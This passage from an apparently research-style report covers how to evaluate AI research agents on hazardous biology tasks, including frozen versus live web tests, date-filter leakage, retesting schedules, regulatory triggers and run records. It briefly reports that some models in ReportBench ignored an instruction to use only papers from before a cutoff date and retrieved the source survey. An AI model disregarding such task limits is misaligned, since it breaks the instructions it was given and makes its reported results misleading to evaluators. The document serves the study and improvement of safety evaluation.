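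Stored pages make an odd result easier to interpret. On the company's leaderboard of June 2026, which covers 169 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.502 at its high setting, below the 0.553 of the older Opus 4.6. If the models had searched the live web, the lower score might have been because useful pages had disappeared between the two runs. Stored pages make that explanation much less likely, so the main candidates are chance, the fit between the model and the harness, or a real decline.

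Commercial research products, the systems that most people use, couldn't connect to RetroSearch's fixed version of the web, so Bosse and colleagues tested them only on the live web. They left about a quarter of the tasks out of these tests because those tasks work only if the evaluator can block a page containing the answer.

### Date filters and what gets through them

Researchers who test how well models forecast rely heavily on date filters. They ask a model about past events whose outcomes they know, and let it search only for pages from before the outcome. This method, like the date-limited runs of Han and colleagues, depends on the search engine having the right date for each page and on the page not having changed since that date.

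In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often later information gets through date filters. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, set Google's date filter to the day each question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

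| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the chosen date | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave away a major part of the answer or more | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The rating model gave the same rating as human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. The lower two rows also depend on how many pages the team fetched, so an agent that reads ten pages per question would encounter fewer leaks than these figures suggest.

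El Lahib and colleagues found several causes of the leaks. Site owners update old pages without changing the publication date. A news article from 2016 can carry a sidebar with headlines from 2023. Some pages give the wrong date themselves. One listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A model can also learn from what a page leaves out. If a timeline of a conflict runs to 2025 and lists no war, the model can infer that no war broke out.

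The leaks made forecasts look much better. The team used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that revealed all or a major part of the answer. This difference probably overstates the effect on an ordinary test, because every question had a page that revealed the answer, and the model received the leaky pages without the many clean ones that would normally surround them.

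Date filters are less reliable for earlier dates. With Google, 46% of pages contained information from after the chosen date when that date was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, presumably because the older pages had had longer to change.

Later events can influence date-filtered search results even if every page returned was written before the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until 2021. The engine was using present-day information to rank old pages. Similarly, a 2019 paper that became famous in 2025 might rank near the top of a search limited to 2019, and an agent would find it more easily than anyone could have at the time.

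A second filter can remove many of the leaks. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, combined a date-limited search with a language model that checked each result for later information before the agent saw it. The checker never saw the question, so it couldn't pass on hints about the answer. An audit found leaks in 1.37% of the results that remained. That is far below 33%, though Ma and colleagues used a different search service and different questions, and their agents saw short snippets, which have less room for leaks than whole pages. Their agents could make four searches with five results each. If leaks are independent, the probability that 20 results include at least one is

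$$1-(1-0.0137)^{20} \approx 0.24$$

so a low rate per result can still affect about a quarter of the longest runs.

Strict date filters discard useful old pages that also contain new material. If a recent headline appears beside a paper's summary, the filter removes the whole page, so the agent misses the summary and its score falls. Paleka and colleagues suggest restricting searches to sources with clear and reliable dates. In biology, bibliographic databases would be the natural choice, although one article can have several publication dates.

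Even a perfect date filter could only remove pages. It couldn't bring back a page that has disappeared since January or restore a paywall that was lifted in March. A July run with a January filter therefore searches July's web with some results removed, so it doesn't test an agent on the web as it was in January.

### The argument over live and frozen tests

The argument for live tests is that a safety assessment should establish what someone could obtain with a system now. That person would use today's web, which differs from a frozen corpus, so a frozen test measures a past risk.

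The first premise holds for a decision about release, but developers also run tests for other reasons, such as checking whether a change in training worked. The second is true of almost every user, although people with different subscriptions can reach different parts of that web. The third is a matter of degree. A corpus from last week lacks very few new papers, but it may lack many older ones that its builder never found, so even an up-to-date corpus can represent the web poorly. *TimeWarp* similarly argues that the stable conditions of simulated websites often lead to results that don't carry over to real ones.

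The opposing argument is that a difference between two scores can be attributed to the models only if everything else was the same. On this view, no live result can show that one model is better than another, because something else always differs on the live web. Ma and colleagues say only that changing web pages and search results make it difficult to attribute a change in scores directly to the models.

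Two models searching the live literature in the same week can still be compared fairly for that week. The case for freezing the documents is much stronger when the older model is no longer available, or when an outsider wants to check the result a year later. Even with fixed documents, the gap in scores between two models depends on the search engine as well as the models. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 with some search engines and lost to it with others.

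Much of the dispute over live and frozen tests comes from people asking different questions, but the tests can still disagree when someone has to decide whether to release an agent. The live score should normally count for more, because a low frozen score may only mean that a page is missing from the corpus. A high frozen score still matters when the live score is low, because it shows what the agent could do if sites stopped blocking it.

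### What both tests together can support

Suppose an evaluator runs the old model on the live web and a new corpus in January, and the new model on both in July.

| | Live score higher in July | Live score about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen score higher | The model improved, and users can obtain more | The model improved, but search or access probably got worse |
| Frozen score about the same | Users can obtain more, probably because of new papers, easier access or better search | Neither test found a change |

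These interpretations need checking. A newer model may do better on the frozen corpus because it learned the documents in training, so the evaluator should also run it without tools, as Bosse and colleagues did with their models. In the lower left cell, the model may have improved in a way that doesn't show on the corpus, such as finding sources that weren't stored in it. Running an old model again on the live web in July would help tell these cases apart.

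The frozen scores can also give a rough estimate of how the new model would have scored on the live web in January, which can no longer be measured. In the earlier example, the old model scored 40% on the live web in January. Suppose it scored 38% on a corpus collected that month, and the new model scores 47% on the same corpus in July. Adding back the 2 points that the old model lost gives an estimate of 49%. This assumes that moving to stored pages lowers both models' scores equally. In *Deep Research Bench*, the change ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 4, so the estimate could easily be off by several points.

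### Copyright, age and hazard

A corpus for biology needs full texts, but copyright limits who can share them. A university that subscribes to a journal usually can't give copies of its articles to another laboratory. Ning and colleagues had the same difficulty with web pages, so users of their 2022 collection must sign a licence that allows only research use and reflects the copyright conditions. Publishers might accept similar terms for a biology corpus. Without their agreement, an evaluator could include only open articles, which would permanently exclude many methods sections. The evaluator could instead publish a list of articles for each laboratory to download, but laboratories with different subscriptions would end up with different corpora.

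Ageing harms the test's relevance more than its scoring. Because the rubric and corpus date from the same month, the January answer about counting pollen stays correct for the January documents. But the test reflects less and less of what a user could find today. Bosse and colleagues expect to collect new snapshots from time to time and repeat the whole evaluation. Scores on the new snapshot won't be comparable with the old ones unless at least one model runs on both.

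The hardest of these problems is hazard, because testing whether an agent can gather scattered sensitive papers requires someone to gather them first. BrowseComp-Plus is useful to researchers partly because Chen and colleagues published which documents support which question. For a dangerous topic, the same kind of file would give anyone who downloaded it the papers the agent was supposed to find. Distractors would not hide those papers if the labels were included.

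A trusted institution could restrict access to the corpus by holding it, running other people's agents on it and releasing only the scores, with the labels and the rubric on a separate system. DeepResearchGym shows that agents can search a collection remotely without the agents' owners having a copy. Its operators log queries only if users agree, but an institution holding a sensitive corpus would want to log every query.

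This arrangement makes errors harder to find, because few outsiders can check for missing papers or wrong labels. Closed models are also a difficulty, because the developer must either install the model at the institution or receive the sensitive texts on its servers each time the agent reads a page. An institution could address some of these objections by building a second corpus the same way on a harmless subject, such as bird migration, and publishing all of it. Outsiders could then examine the full method and would have to trust the institution only about the contents of the restricted corpus.

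## How long a result stays valid and when to test again

A developer who tests an agent in March may still cite the result in December, even though the web the agent searches has changed. Negative results tend to go out of date sooner than positive ones. An agent that succeeded in March can probably still do the task in December, but one that failed might now succeed if a new paper, a better search tool or a newly opened archive has supplied what was missing.

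### Why a failure expires sooner

To succeed, an agent needs only one set of reachable pages and a series of searches that leads to them. One clean success shows that such a route exists, while a failure shows only that the agent didn't find one on that attempt. Even on the day of the test, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and thirty failures in thirty attempts with a rate as high as 9.5% (the upper ends of one-sided 95% intervals).

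A failure also applies only to the harness in which it happened. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had agents write literature surveys from 100 prompts and checked whether the cited pages supported the statements. When they gave OpenAI's o3 a search engine, a page reader and at most five tool calls, the sources supported 31% of its cited statements. For OpenAI's deep research product, which also runs on o3, the figure was 79%. An evaluator who had tested only the first set-up might have concluded that o3 couldn't write a reliably sourced report. Li and colleagues suspect that the product includes extra training, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. The product also found barely more of the papers that human experts had cited (3.3% against 3.1%).

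Access can shrink as well as grow. A publisher can end a period of free access, a site can block automated visitors, and a search service can close. Whether negative results really expire sooner depends on how often each kind of change happens. Let $h$ be the monthly rate at which tasks the agent can't do become possible, and $g$ the rate at which tasks it can do become impossible. If both rates are constant, the probability that a correct negative result is still correct after $t$ months is

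$$P_{\text{neg}}(t)=\frac{g+h\,e^{-(g+h)t}}{g+h}$$

For a positive result, $g$ and $h$ swap places. The rates in the table are invented.

| Tasks becoming possible, per month | Tasks becoming impossible, per month | Negative result still correct after a year | Positive result still correct after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 71% | 90% |
| 2% | 2% | 81% | 81% |
| 1% | 3% | 90% | 71% |

The argument fails if access shrinks faster than it grows. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for aggregation tasks. In biology, access looks more likely to grow than to shrink, because the literature accumulates and funders are pushing for open access, while a block usually removes one copy of a finding that may exist elsewhere. But websites are putting up more barriers to agents, so this could change.

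Another reason for the asymmetry, specific to safety, is that people keep what they find. If an agent could assemble an account in June and a publisher closed its archive in July, anyone who ran the agent in June still has the account. Later closures don't change whether someone could have obtained it by a certain date, so $g$ is effectively zero for that question. With $g$ at zero and $h$ at 3%, a negative result is still correct in 70% of cases after one year and 49% after two.

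Positive results can also become less significant. If someone publishes a review that covers every point in the rubric, the agent will still succeed, but it will add little because a person with an ordinary search engine will succeed too. A developer who wants to lift a safeguard because the agent failed a later test should first rerun the harness that succeeded before and find the step that no longer works. If that step failed because a site blocked the agent's request, the safeguard should stay, because the agent could regain access the next week.

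How long a negative result lasts also depends on how far the score was from the threshold. A rough latest date for the next test is

$$t=\frac{\text{threshold}-\text{upper limit of the score}}{\text{gain per month from changes in the web}}$$

With a threshold of 55%, an upper limit of 45% and a gain of 8 points in six months, $t$ is seven and a half months. If the upper limit is 53%, it is six weeks. The formula assumes steady growth, but one good review article could raise the score more than a year of small changes would. The evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that the result will stay valid for the whole of $t$.

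### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in systematic reviews, which also gather scattered findings into one account. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) examined 100 reviews of treatments published between 1995 and 2005 for signs that later evidence had made them out of date. They looked for numerical changes, where a main result or a result on deaths gained or lost statistical significance, or the size of the effect changed by at least half. They also looked for differences that would affect treatment, such as newly discovered harm.

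Such a sign appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time before one appeared was 5.5 years. It appeared within two years of publication for 23% of the reviews and within one year for 15%. If the risk were the same every year, a median of 5.5 years would imply about 22% within two years and 12% within one. These are close to the observed figures, so there was apparently no initial period in which a review was safe from new evidence.

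In 7% of the reviews, the sign had already appeared by the time the review was published. If we count from the end of the literature search instead of from publication, only 4% had a sign within a year and 11% within two. An assessment should likewise be dated from the day the agent searched. The system cards for deep research, ChatGPT agent and Claude Mythos 5.1 don't include the dates when the biology tests were run, so a reader who counts from publication will think the results are more recent than they are.

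A later study found that conclusions change much less often. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, followed 682 reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews. By June 2017, the teams had updated 293 of them. Of the 204 updates that pooled the results for a main outcome, only eight (4%) changed a conclusion. The two studies counted different things, since Shojania and colleagues would have counted an effect that shrank by half even if the treatment still worked. Bashir and colleagues also counted changed conclusions only among updated reviews.

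The reviews' evidence went out of date faster than their conclusions. Among the 60 reviews that gained new trials, the median review covered 90% of the available trial participants a year after publication, and 74% by the time its team searched again.

Reviews go out of date faster in fields where researchers publish more. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that reviews in such fields stay current for just under three years. Reviews of COVID-19 went out of date even faster. In *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) examined 25 "living" reviews, which their teams had meant to update continually. Twelve of the teams published at least one update, and six of those reviews reported changed conclusions in the latest version.

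These figures probably overstate how long a negative aggregation result lasts. An assessment can become outdated when a paywall comes down or a search engine improves, but neither change makes a review wrong. A review also usually reports an average over many trials, which one small new trial rarely changes, whereas a single paper may contain the one step an agent was missing. And reviewers search systematically for everything relevant, whereas an agent may have failed simply because it overlooked an existing paper. On the other hand, many new papers repeat what is already known and wouldn't raise the agent's score. The medical studies are better evidence for the narrower conclusions that some results become outdated almost at once and that the right interval for retesting depends on the field.

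### Testing by the calendar or after an event

The simplest policy is to repeat the test at fixed intervals. If changes come at random, testing every six months detects a change after three months on average and six at most. Testing every three months halves the delay but doubles the cost, and much of that money may go on confirming the old result. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results of Cochrane Pregnancy and Childbirth Reviews* reports that only 3% to 9% of updates to Cochrane reviews change the results and conclusions, and questions whether Cochrane's two-year rule for updates suits every review.

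Fixed dates are also easy to miss. Six of the COVID-19 teams had planned updates every four to six months, and only one kept to its schedule. In interviews with De Silva and colleagues, authors blamed slow editing, lost funding, fading commitment and the work of screening search results. As a result, 16 reviews of treatment or prevention included 118 studies when, by the researchers' count, they could have included 119 more. An evaluator who announces a test every six months needs the money and staff for it in advance.

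The alternative is to test again when something relevant happens.

| Event | Cost of watching for it | What the evaluator can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a new search tool | Low for the developer, who makes the change | Changes that a search provider doesn't announce |
| The agent gets a connection to a literature database | Low for the developer | Growth of the database after the test |
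| A major paper or review appears | High, because experts have to follow the field | Many small papers that add up to the same thing |
| A publisher or website changes access | Moderate; a program can try a sample of pages every week | Copies of the same papers on other sites |

The top two events are the easiest to notice and can have a large effect. In the *EMBL AI Librarian* test, replacing ordinary web search with a literature tool raised GPT-5.4's score by almost nine points. Following the literature takes far more work. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* reports that a repeat search, three years after a review of animal studies of nerve pain, found 11,000 new publications to screen. A language model could do some of the screening, but for a hazardous topic the list of papers to watch for is sensitive too.

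An evaluator should define in advance which events will require a new test. In an appendix on method, Shojania (2007) defined a "pivotal" new trial as one at least three times as large as the previous largest, or one published in any of five leading medical journals, which anyone can check. For an aggregation assessment, the rule might be to test again when one new public page covers at least half the points in the rubric, or when a publisher that holds at least a tenth of the sources changes its access rules. Without such a rule, the developer has to judge whether an event matters at a time when a new test could delay a product.

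New evidence alone doesn't seem to prompt reviewers to update quickly. Bashir and colleagues compared reviews for which a relevant new trial appeared within a year with reviews for which none did. The median time to an update was 25 months with an early trial and 34 months without one, but only 15 reviews had an early trial, so the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.05). The eight reviews whose conclusions changed had gone longer without an update than the rest (48 months against 33), perhaps partly because the evidence had more time to change.

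Scheduled and event-triggered retests work best together, because gradual growth triggers no event and a sudden change can come the day after a scheduled test. With little extra work, evaluators can also run a short monthly check in which an anchor model attempts a few harmless tasks on the live web. Given the standard deviations used earlier (4 points between dates and 6 between runs), two monthly checks would have to differ by about 20 points to rule out ordinary variation if each had one run, or about 14 if each had four. The check would therefore detect a broken search tool or a newly opened archive that matters for its tasks, but could miss a rise of 8 points over six months, which the full scheduled test is meant to catch.

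Testing also needs a stopping rule. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* advises teams to set one in the protocol, and reports that the medical journal *The BMJ* reassesses the need for a living review after two years. An evaluator could stop testing an agent when its developer withdraws it, unless the model's weights are public, because other people could then connect the model to newer search tools. An evaluator could also stop after a clear positive result if full safeguards are already in place.

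### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers whose models pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and the Commission can enforce the Act for these models from 2 August 2026.

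The Code requires a full risk assessment before a developer puts a model on the market, and again under the conditions in Measure 7.6. Between full assessments, it requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's life. Developers choose these points and have to justify them. The Code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the computing power a model uses to answer, or "affordances", which roughly means the tools and access a model has. A new search tool can therefore trigger a light evaluation even if the model's weights stay the same, but only if the developer has made such changes a trigger. If the result is worrying, the developer has to consider a deeper or full assessment.

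Growth in public knowledge isn't on that list, though a trigger based on time would catch it indirectly. Developers following the Code also gather information that doesn't depend on the model, for example through web searches and literature reviews, but only as a step within a full assessment. They would therefore find a new paper during an assessment that had already begun, and the paper wouldn't normally prompt a new assessment unless the monitoring that the Code requires after release picked it up.

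Developers who sign the Code also have to review their safety framework at least every 12 months. This review covers the procedures and whether the developer has followed them, and doesn't require running old tests again. In a full assessment, developers needn't repeat the parts of earlier ones that are "still appropriate". It is hard to judge whether that applies to a test an agent once failed on the live web, and the developer makes that judgment first.

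In Anthropic's 2025 policy, the triggers for new testing depended only on the model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that compares AI companies' safety practices, summarised the policy as requiring full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) or six months of fine-tuning. On that summary, neither a much better search tool nor the publication of an important paper would have triggered full testing of an agent whose model had not changed. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Its *Risk Report* from this year at least states the date up to which it covers the company's models, so readers can tell how much time has passed since then.

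American guidance covers how to test but not when. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from the standards agency NIST, introduced a draft guide to automated tests of language models. The draft covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. Adoption is voluntary, so no one is obliged to test again when tools or public knowledge change.

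*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the European Union and nine countries, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The guide advises evaluators to design tests that allow comparisons over time, but it doesn't set a date or event for a new test. It doesn't cover tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Its advice to turn off internet access where it isn't essential doesn't apply to an aggregation assessment, which needs that access.

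### The minimum record of a run

A later evaluator can explain a changed score only if someone recorded the conditions of the earlier run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, and separate logs of the grader. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings. If the agent searches live sources, evaluators need to record several more items. The right-hand column is a suggestion for tests on hazardous biology.

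| Item | What to record | Publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, reasoning settings, safeguards on or off | Yes |
| Harness | Code version, prompts, tools, limits on steps and time | Yes, except prompts that reveal the task |
| Search provider | Name, product version, filters | Yes |
| Dates | Start and end of every run, with time zone | Yes |
| Network | Country, type of connection, subscriptions | Yes, in general terms |
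| Queries | Exact wording and order | No |
| Ranked results | Every hit the agent received, in order | No |
| Saved pages | The text the agent read | No |
| Blocked sites | The evaluator's blocklist, and every site that refused the agent | Only the number of refusals |
| Rubric | Version, date and verdict on each point | Only the version, date and total |

A model's name doesn't fully identify what was tested, because different providers may run the same model with different limits or at lower numerical precision, which can weaken it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests comparing a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. It also recommends three-part version numbers for tests. If a rubric starts as 1.0.0, correcting a typing error makes it 1.0.1, accepting a second method of counting pollen makes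 it 1.1.0, and redesigning the tasks makes it 2.0.0.

*ReportBench* illustrates the upper half of the table well. Li and colleagues report when they collected the answers (14 to 25 July), the product settings they switched on, the services that supplied search results and pages, and the limit of five tool calls for models without a built-in research product. A reader can therefore tell that o3's 31% came from a tightly limited harness. A 12-day window is precise enough for most purposes, but each run's record should have its own date in case a search service changed partway through.

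They also kept every intermediate output from their citation check, so a person can see which passage the grader matched with which statement. A record needs to include the agent's behaviour as well as its instructions. Each of their prompts told the agent to use only papers from before a certain date, but some models ignored this and retrieved the survey on which the task was based. Someone who had saved only the prompts would think that the date limit had worked.

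In *VistaHop*, He, Yue and colleagues (2026) keep an unusually full record of their tasks, which ask models to answer questions about images through long chains of searches. For each chain, they store every link between two facts, the evidence for it, where that evidence came from and how confident they were in it. They also record how they generated and checked each finished task. A biology rubric with this structure would be easier to maintain, because when a journal retracts a paper, the evaluator could look up every point that depends on it instead of rereading the whole rubric.

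The text an agent reads takes little space to store. If it reads 20 pages of 10,000 characters for each of 100 tasks, the text takes up about 20 megabytes. The main difficulty in biology is that the saved records can be hazardous. The queries, results and pages from a successful run would help someone repeat it, and a chain of evidence like those in *VistaHop* would help even more. Records of failed runs need as much protection as those of successful ones, because they may contain most of the steps.

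The evaluator can seal these parts and still let others check them later. One way is to publish a cryptographic hash of the whole archive, a short code that anyone with the files can recalculate and that changes if even one character does. The evaluator should add random data before calculating the hash, so that outsiders can't test guesses about a small file against it. An authorised inspector who opens the archive two years later can then confirm that it is the original. The inspector could be a government body with a legal duty of confidentiality. Under the European Commission's Code, for example, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers send to the EU's AI Office.
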